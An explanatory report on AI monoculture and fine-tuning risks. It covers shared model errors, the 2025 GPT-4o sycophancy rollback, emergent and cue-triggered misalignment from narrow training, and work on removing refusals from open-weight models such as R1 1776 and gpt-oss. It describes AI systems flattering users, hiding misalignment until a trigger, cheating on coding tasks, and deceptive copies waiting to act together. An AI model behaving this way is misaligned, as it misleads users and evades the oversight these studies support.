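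If the error comes from chance during training, fresh runs on the same data do help. If a model misjudges a particular applicant in 20% of runs, the chance that three independent runs all misjudge that applicant is only 0.8%. Cohen and colleagues prove their results for simple yes-or-no classifiers, and the guarantee for repeated runs needs an extra condition on the training method. Still, the distinction probably applies to language models too. Different developers train them on much of the same public text, which Spiro suggests as one explanation for his result. Hospitals that train a sepsis model on their own patients' data remove this shared cause, although they keep the vendor's choice of inputs and algorithm.

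### How much agreement is too much

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that claims of excessive agreement depend on what the analyst expects independent models to do. It reanalyses data from the 2025 study, which Garg also worked on.

The main issue is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Both score 70% overall. An analyst who knows only these scores would expect the models to be both right or both wrong on 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). But even if their errors on each question are independent, they will match on 70.5%, because both tend to fail on the hard half. The analyst could easily mistake the extra 12.5 points for a sign of common origins.

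When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, the apparent excess agreement on HELM shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. There may have been little monoculture to begin with, or the method may have hidden it, because it can estimate a question's difficulty only from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. The researchers showed this effect by analysing OpenAI's models alone. Their errors appeared almost unrelated, and the correlation emerged only as the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

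Faulty tests can make models appear to share errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions on which all 37 models in its sample were marked wrong. All 37 gave the same answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others. But some agreement of this kind arose because the test was flawed, so the models had not necessarily made a mistake.

The choice of baseline hardly matters to someone who wants a second model to catch the first one's errors. If both models give the same wrong answer, the check has failed, whether the question was hard or the models had learned from the same text. The baseline matters more when deciding how to fix the problem. Training a model on different data may remove a shared blind spot, but it won't help much with questions that are hard for any model. For those, a human expert or a different kind of test is likely to be a better use of the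 money.

### How a better shared model can lead to worse decisions

The danger discussed so far is that a hidden fault appears in every copy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own interviewers or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

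A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. There are three candidates, two good and one poor. The algorithm always ranks a good candidate first, and it ranks the poor one second 55% of the time and last 45%. Interviewers rank the poor candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The order of the two good candidates is random. A firm hiring alone should use the algorithm, since it would be certain to get a good candidate, compared with an 80% chance using interviewers.

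If both firms use the algorithm, the first to choose always gets a good candidate and the second does so 45% of the time, for an average of 72.5%. If both use interviewers, the first firm gets a good candidate 80% of the time. In the 20% of cases where it takes the poor candidate, the second firm always gets a good one. In the other 80%, the second firm's interviewers pick the remaining good candidate 60% of the time. The second firm's chance of getting a good candidate is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%, and the average for the two firms is 74%.

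| Chance that a firm makes a good hire | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 72.5% | 89% |
| Firm uses interviewers | 70% | 74% |

Each firm does better using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The second firm to choose must pick from the same ranking after its top candidate has been taken, whereas a separate set of interviewers would have assessed the remaining candidates anew.

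Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. These conditions hold in several standard models of ranking, but not all. In one common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in a simulation with 15 candidates, two firms did better with the same ranking than with separate, equally accurate ones.

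The losses in their examples are small. In a case with three candidates, total quality fell by about 4%, and with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result was 0.551 instead of 0.552. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the interviewers, sharing it is better for everyone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a related model with any number of firms and sources of advice. It shows that when each firm acts in its own interest, the total is never less than half of the best achievable, as long as the rankings satisfy an assumption that the paper describes as natural. The paper calls this "rather reassuring", but the limit still allows large losses, up to half of the best achievable total.

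Kim and colleagues tested the theory with real résumés and job descriptions, in simulated markets where language models ranked the applicants. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same model, as the theory predicts. They did best when each used the latest model from a different company. The latest models' errors were more correlated than those of models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the correlation.

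### Whether a shared model shuts people out

A more familiar objection to monoculture is that it can exclude the same person everywhere. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors have raised this objection to hiring software. An applicant rejected by one firm's software can try another firm, but that doesn't help if every firm uses the same software.

Kim and colleagues' simulations give some support to the worry. In a market of 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, although the firms used a variety of language models. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the share would probably be above 0.3% even without shared errors.

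Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that what holds for interviews need not hold for jobs. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 theorem, but here he defends monoculture against most objections. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people are left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Once the first firm has hired its top-ranked applicant, the runner-up is first in line at the next firm, so firms that share a ranking do not all reject the same people.

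Critics also fear that one biased algorithm could exclude a whole ethnic group or sex, whereas 90 algorithms are unlikely to share a bias. Hedden and Raghavan answer that many algorithms can exclude a group without any of them being strongly biased. An applicant could be second on all 90 lists and still get no job, if each firm hires a different favourite. Without further information about the algorithms, they see no reason to think either system is more likely to exclude a group. But with a shared algorithm, investigators can find and correct bias in one place.

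Applicants who get offers may benefit when all firms use the same model. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, these applicants ended up in jobs they preferred, because several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose. Being able to apply for many jobs also gave people less of an advantage. Sending thirty applications instead of one roughly doubled the chance of getting a job when firms shared a model, but multiplied it by seven when firms chose at random.

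Hedden and Raghavan concede that a monoculture loses information, because several different algorithms together contain more than any one of equal quality. They also concede that it is less likely to try unusual candidates and learn how they turn out. They suggest combining the algorithms into an ensemble, a single program that uses all of their rankings, which every firm could then share. This could do at least as well as separate algorithms, but they are unsure whether it is practical, since someone would still have to pay to train all the separate models and rival companies would have to make them available.

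The reply about exclusion relies on the number of jobs being fixed. That is reasonable for hiring, but many AI systems apply a threshold instead. A lender may refuse everyone below a certain score, and a sepsis alarm does not sound for any patient whose score is too low. When a sepsis model misses a patient, no other patient benefits. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed thresholds, more people would be accepted if firms used different algorithms. So the original worry about shared errors still applies to medical alarms and safety filters.

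### Whether alignment is copied as well

Misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended, could be much worse than a wrong answer. Some AI safety researchers expect advanced AI systems to be either all aligned or all misaligned, to about the same degree.

One argument that copies are likely to fail together is that copying and fine-tuning a model is much cheaper than training one, so most organisations will pay to use a leading model instead of building a rival. Those that do build one will probably follow a recipe that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use their current models to help build the next ones, which could pass on any misalignment.

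If they are right, the alignment of the first very capable model matters a great deal, since there may be no well-aligned systems to counter a misaligned one. There may also be little warning. A lone deceptive system risks being replaced by one with different goals, so it might act early and fail. Thousands of copies with the same goal would have less reason to hurry and could wait until they could act together.

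Critics agree that companies will use similar methods but doubt that this leads to similar alignment. Companies fine-tune models on very different data for different tasks, and a model's behavior may depend heavily on this fine-tuning. Defenders reply that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model mostly directs it to a task it can already do and leaves its underlying goals unchanged. In later experiments, training on a narrow task changed a model's behavior well beyond that task. This supports the critics and suggests that a model derived from an aligned parent is not necessarily aligned.

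The critics also question how well the copies would cooperate. Humans are very alike and still fight, and two identical systems that serve different users may have conflicting aims. Similarity also doesn't make a model good at hiding, and developers may catch one that deceives clumsily long before it could do serious damage. The defenders answer that a model too clumsy to hide would never leave the laboratory. They compare the dangerous case to a mutiny, in which the crew keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain gets no warning even though discontent has grown gradually. The two sides disagree partly about whether a discovery in the laboratory counts as a warning or whether someone has to be harmed first.

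The argument is hard to dispute for exact copies, although different prompts and software can make them behave differently. For derivatives, it depends on how much the new training changes, and for separately trained models, it depends on whether similar methods produce similar goals. Evidence that language models share wrong answers on tests does not settle whether they share goals, since two models can make the same factual mistakes and still respond quite differently to a harmful instruction.

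### One faulty update, withdrawn in days

The developer of a hosted model may be able to correct a fault for every user at once. The calculation for ten copies leaves out this possibility and treats the fault as permanent.

OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

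According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal data showed that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem without altering any weights. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of the model. This took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days.

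The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. During post-training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

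OpenAI had tested the new version on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. Such a trial should limit the damage from a shared fault, but only if it measures that fault. The users in the trial seemed to like the model, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good. OpenAI later called that decision wrong and said it will treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a release.

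Restoring the old version removed the update but not the general tendency toward sycophancy. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix for sycophancy and thought it affected the whole industry. If they were right, other companies' models may well have had a milder form of the same fault, which further limits what a user gains by switching.

### Why downloaded copies keep their faults

Both of OpenAI's remedies depended on OpenAI running the model itself, and users got the corrected version without doing anything. Someone who runs a downloaded model writes their own system prompt. To get a corrected version, they have to hear about it, decide to install it and check that it works with the rest of their software.

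Derivatives are harder to correct than exact copies. A company that has fine-tuned every weight of a faulty parent model can't just replace its files with the corrected version, because it would lose its own training. It has to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected parent and then repeat its tests. An adapter is easier to move because it is a separate set of small matrices, but it was trained with the old weights and may work less well with the new ones. If other people have quantised or merged the derivative, they have to redo their work too, and there may be no complete list of them.

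Keeping one's own copy does protect against bad updates, since they can't reach it without the owner's consent. A company running a downloaded model would have avoided anything like the April 2025 release until it chose to upgrade, and a careful owner can let others find the faults in a new version first. But this doesn't protect against a fault that was already in the weights when people downloaded them. Every copy starts out with that fault and keeps it until its owner acts.

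## How narrow retraining changes a model's wider conduct: the insecure-code experiment

A company that fine-tunes a copy of a language model for one task may also change how it behaves on everything else. The copy can then behave much worse than the parent model that the developer tested. In the best-known example, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and it began praising Nazis and giving violent advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Other teams have since reproduced it, though they disagree about its size, its cause and how easily more training removes it.

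### The experiment and its controls

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first made the experiment public in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the answer includes a line that lets anyone on the computer read, change or run the copy. The user hasn't asked for the flaw, and the answer doesn't mention it. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

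The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. They sampled many answers to each question, had an unmodified GPT-4o score them from 0 to 100 for harm, and used a similar check to remove incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. In one answer, the fine-tuned model suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a killer. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. The less capable GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o.

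These rates are averages over eight questions that the researchers chose, so an ordinary user would probably see fewer bad answers. Betley and colleagues also accept that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

Betley and colleagues trained three other sets of models to narrow down the cause. The first learned from secure answers to the same kind of coding requests and did not become misaligned, so neither fine-tuning alone nor training on code can explain the result. The second learned from the same insecure answers, but this time the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models also behaved well on the eight questions, so insecure code alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause misalignment. The researchers suggest that the apparent intent matters, because an assistant that slips a flaw into someone's program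 looks malicious in a way that one supplying a flawed example for a lecture does not.

The researchers trained the third set of models to comply with harmful requests. These models complied, but they did not show the same broad misalignment as the insecure-code models. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions, so emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusals.

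A customer who stopped the training early to avoid misalignment would have a model that had only partly learned the coding task. The researchers tested an open-weight model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten steps during training. After about 40 steps, the insecure-code models began to show more misalignment than the secure-code ones, but the models kept improving at the coding task after that.

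### Why bad code affects answers about other things

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. During pre-training, a model learns to continue text by all sorts of writers and fictional characters, and post-training then makes it answer as one of them, a helpful assistant. Owain Evans, who supervised the experiment, makes this argument in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. An assistant that is malicious about Python and kind about everything else would fit the examples of code with hidden flaws, but such a character hardly ever appears in the pre-training text. A generally malicious character fits the examples just as well and appears often. Evans says the explanation is incomplete, because neural networks can also learn very narrow habits.

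He describes another experiment that fits this account. His team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless answers to personal questions, such as who its favourite composer was, that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the training data.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. For every token, a model computes a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. The researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" out of 2.1 million. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable theme.

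They measured how strongly each feature was active on their test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then tested these by "steering", which means adding a feature to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment, and the researchers read the texts that activated each one most strongly. The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Several of the others responded to sarcasm or satire.

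Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation that the feature affects behaviour. After researchers rewarded them for bad answers, some of OpenAI's reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in the working they write out before answering.

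Wang and colleagues found the same effect with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The *Nature* version of the insecure-code study and OpenAI's paper both mainly used data generated by language models, so it is less certain that ordinary human mistakes would have the same effect.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that the character is there from the start, because its method extracts the persona from a model before any narrow training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and Betley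 and colleagues saw it in a Qwen model that had only been pre-trained.

### A quick repair

Wang and colleagues also found that a small amount of good data could apparently reverse the misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after it had been trained on 6,000 insecure examples. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, though 35 times four is 140.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the insecure code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

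Mixing good examples with the bad ones from the start also helped limit misalignment. In sets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. But inside the model, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

### Models that pass the standard test

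*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), co-written by some of the original team, showed that a model can pass the standard test and still be misaligned in certain contexts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were normal. With 20% fish recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the researchers changed the boring road trip in one question to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

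The researchers repeated the test with insecure code, and the cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. For models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, the cue was a note that the user was preparing materials for a class.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, questions with a cue |
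|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

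The cue brings back the habit of writing bad code, along with harmful advice and extreme opinions on all kinds of subjects. There was already some evidence of this in the original experiment, where GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

The table shows that dilution worked poorly. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned without the cue, so the standard questions gave hardly any information about how much bad data the model had seen. Adding good data afterwards worked much better. The 0.41% rate with the cue is about ten times the rate without it, but that is only about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers each, three models), which a customer might accept for many uses.

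The last row weakens the evidence from one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 learned harmful behavior from insecure code that users had requested for a good reason, but showed it only when the question mentioned a class. GPT-4o hardly showed it, at 0.3%, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the cue. The intent behind the examples still seems to matter, but a harmless explanation in the training data did not make the insecure code safe to train on.

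Developers use a similar idea, called inoculation prompting, as a remedy. They add an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will behave that way only when it receives the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example. GPT-4.1 then behaved much better when tested without a system prompt, but some innocent prompts, such as an instruction to be truth-seeking, produced misaligned answers. In the Hitler experiment, even a prompt opposite in meaning to the training instruction could bring the character back.

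Inoculation prompting works better under conditions closer to commercial training. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers and then given the exact instruction used in training. Its answers were misaligned 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Anthropic has used the method in training its Claude models, and Dubiński and colleagues cite its finding that the method cut misalignment by 75% to 90%. They also cite the same Anthropic study's finding on safety training for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training on conversations removed the model's misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools.

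### Doubts about the size of the effect

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it fragile. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to repair the model, and the second round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice did misalign the model.

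OpenAI's quick repair might have a similar weakness, but Rao and colleagues did not test it. They used a different model and mainly one type of data, whereas Wang and colleagues' repair worked with both secure code and health advice. Before relying on such a repair, a developer should at least check that the good and bad examples don't differ in length or style.

A second doubt is that, when the rate of misaligned answers is low, the test cannot distinguish malicious training data from data that is merely odd. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers after fine-tuning on harmless but unusual preferences. Of the coherent answers, 54 out of 918 (5.9%) were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 out of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on scatological ones. Another team had found a rate of 4.0% after training on malicious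 code.

General damage to the models may be part of the reason. Nearly a quarter of the first model's 1,200 answers were incoherent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that readers of a single rate can mistake lost ability for changed conduct, and that the rate depends on the judge, the cut-off score and the choice of questions. A single rate also doesn't show the type of misbehaviour, which matters because a bank and a hospital would not be equally concerned about each type. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

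These objections are strongest for small effects in small models. They don't explain the 20% rate for GPT-4o or the 50% rate for GPT-4.1 well, because models trained on secure code in the same way stayed near zero. But they do make a rate of 4% or 5% weak evidence unless the same study has a control trained on harmless data.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

Before the insecure-code experiment, researchers already knew that fine-tuning could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even harmless training data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung cite that work in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), where they warn that a company adapting a model can undo the original developer's safety measures, such as training the model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons. Some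 people remove refusals on purpose, but a company that fine-tunes a model only to improve its customer service may weaken them without realising it.

Testing whether a model still refuses harmful requests may not reveal emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues tested their misaligned models on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and saw no strong change. A customer who has retrained a model therefore needs to check how the model responds to both harmful and innocent requests.

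Later work has found problems other than lost refusals in models trained on harmless data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on answers that were appropriate in one setting, then testing them in another where the same behaviour would be wrong. To take a hypothetical example, a model that learns to discuss a patient's records with the treating doctor might also discuss them with a neighbour. The models' misalignment rates rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on questions about gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on questions about privacy. The tests covered areas where the researchers expected the training to do harm, so these rates do not apply to harmless data in general.

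Wang and colleagues also saw mild misalignment and some incoherence after five to ten steps of training on harmless text written by people. Fine-tuning usually does what the customer wants without obvious problems of this kind, so a customer who measures only the intended task could easily miss them.

### What a developer can check when it hosts the fine-tuning

A developer that fine-tunes a hosted model for a customer can inspect the training data and the new weights. Dubiński and colleagues thank OpenAI for access to fine-tuning "without safety filters", which implies that OpenAI filters ordinary customers' jobs. Screening can remove openly harmful examples, but it cannot guarantee a safe model, because a dataset's effect depends on more than whether each example looks harmless.

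The developer can also test the finished model. Dubiński and colleagues point out that testers who don't know what a model was trained on are unlikely to guess the cues that set off its misbehaviour. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning has the customer's data, so it can write test questions in the style of the customer's examples. It should test a bank's model, for instance, with general questions in the format of a loan application as well as the usual ones.

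Such a test has to be large to catch rare faults. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 1,000, a test with 800 answers has a 45% chance of finding nothing (0.999⁸⁰⁰). Evans notes that a fault this rare would still affect many people in a service with a billion monthly users. Measuring internal features may help, since the change in the toxic persona feature separated all of Wang and colleagues' misaligned models from the aligned ones. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and they do not claim that the method would find an unfamiliar kind.

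If a fault appears after release, the developer can withdraw the model. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, but allows a faster shutdown for safety or legal reasons. A fine-tuned model also stops working when OpenAI retires the model it was based on. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and several other models, and their owners cannot keep a copy.

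OpenAI is winding down its self-service fine-tuning. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used it have been unable to start. Since 2 July, it has also been closed to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train new fine-tuned models until 6 January 2027 and use existing ones until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI doesn't give a specific reason. A customer who quoted the company's email on its developer forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money and complained that fine-tuning was much of the service's appeal.

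OpenAI is also closing Evals, a platform where developers test models. Existing tests become read-only on 31 October 2026, and the platform is due to shut down on 30 November. Customers who want to keep checking their fine-tuned models will need to move their tests elsewhere.

After January 2027, a customer who finds a fault in one of these models won't be able to fix it by training the model further through the service. Changing the system prompt may reduce the problem, as it did when ChatGPT became sycophantic. Otherwise the customer can switch to a standard model or fine-tune an open-weight one. The open-weight model's developer will not see the training data or test the result.

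## Removing trained refusals from open models: R1 1776 and gpt-oss

Fine-tuning a model can weaken its refusals by accident, but some people retrain open-weight models specifically to remove them, and "uncensored" versions of popular models are easy to find. In February 2025 Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, published a version of a Chinese model that it had retrained to discuss subjects the original avoided. Six months later, OpenAI retrained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, the way a hostile user might, to find out how dangerous it could become once anyone could download it.

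### Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. On subjects that the Chinese government censors, R1 refused to answer or repeated official positions. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, China requires developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values", and DeepSeek's models applied this requirement more strictly than older Chinese models did.

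Perplexity called its version R1 1776. Experts listed about 300 topics censored in China, and the company built a classifier, a program that recognises text on those topics in several languages. It used the classifier to pick 40,000 user prompts, excluding any with personal information. It then fine-tuned R1 on these prompts and factual answers to them, with the reasoning written in R1's usual style. Perplexity said good answers were among the hardest things to find, but The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose its exact sources.

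To check the result, Perplexity gave several models about 1,000 prompts on frequently censored topics and had human and AI judges rate the answers. The judges found that the original R1 censored about 85% of its answers and R1 1776 censored none, compared with about 73% for DeepSeek-V3, 5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% for GPT-4o.

Perplexity also says that R1 1776 reasons as well as the original. On three of four public benchmarks of language and mathematics, the two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. On the fourth, a set of 30 competition problems called AIME 2024, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and R1 80.96%, a gap of about a third of one problem. These results support the claim, at least for the skills tested.

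If a model gives no censored answers to 1,000 prompts, its true rate of censorship on similar prompts is probably below 0.3%, but the test provides little evidence about topics it left out. The judges also rated whether answers were evasive or censored, not whether they were true. In its model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", which is a stronger claim than this test can support, because a frank answer can still be wrong.

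### The refusals returned in a compressed version

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, looked for refusals that a fixed list of prompts might miss. Their program gets a model to name sensitive topics and uses each one to find more. It then tests every topic with six requests for help and records the topic as refused if the model turns down at least half of them. To check the program, they ran it on Tulu-3-8B, whose makers had published their safety training data. The program found 83% of the 36 topics that the makers had trained the model to refuse.

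The researchers tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights, not the full model, which has 671 billion. Meta had trained Llama 3.3, DeepSeek had fine-tuned it to reason like R1, and Perplexity had fine-tuned DeepSeek's version to remove the censorship.

When each of its weights was stored in eight bits, the Perplexity model refused to discuss 10 groups of topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and the Covid-19 pandemic. It refused none of them when the weights were in their original 16 bits. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version described the protests, while the 8-bit version apologised and declined.

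Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals in Perplexity's own paid service. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running a quantised version of the model, although the company had evaluated the unquantised version during development. Perplexity had fixed the fault by 8 April 2025.

The refusals almost certainly came from DeepSeek's training. Llama 3.3, the ancestor of all these models, answered questions on the same topics, so the refusals were introduced later. When the 8-bit model's parent, DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight model, refused a request, it nearly always left its reasoning blank and went straight to an apology. The 8-bit model did the same on Tiananmen. If rounding had merely damaged the model, we would expect garbled or inaccurate answers rather than DeepSeek's pattern of refusal.

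This suggests that Perplexity's retraining had suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it. Rager and colleagues did not establish how quantisation brought it back, but one possible reason is rounding. Fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly. If it raises a weight by 0.003 and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.01, the old and new weights round to the same number in about 70% of cases, and the change disappears. In the other 30%, the rounded weight rises by 0.01. The average change over many weights is still 0.003, so rounding does not just undo the training, but it makes the pattern of changes much coarser. That may be enough to restore the old behaviour if the retrained model was only slightly more likely to produce the new one.

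The finding concerns one model with 70 billion weights, and the full-size R1 1776 may not have the same weakness. But Hugging Face lists 12 quantised versions of the full model, and their makers now have a good reason to test them. The risk probably extends beyond censorship. If a company fine-tunes a model to refuse dangerous requests and then compresses it, the model could lose some of those refusals in the same way, and a test run before compression would not reveal the loss.

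### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated the potential for harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would retrain first. They therefore took a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025, and tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and computer hacking.

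OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with expert knowledge, good equipment, relevant data and at least a million dollars for processor time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. One version of gpt-oss, trained only to stop refusing, complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks. Another had extra training in biology and in using a web browser, and a third was trained on 264 hacking exercises. OpenAI has not released the weights of any of these versions.

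OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a threshold called "High". In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without the model. The researchers compared their versions with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a form of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model. They also compared their versions with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

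The biology version did well on written questions and poorly on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The expert scores below come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Above the expert score of about 20% | Lower |
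| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) | One point higher |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the median expert (42%) | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below a strong individual expert (36.4%) | Lower |

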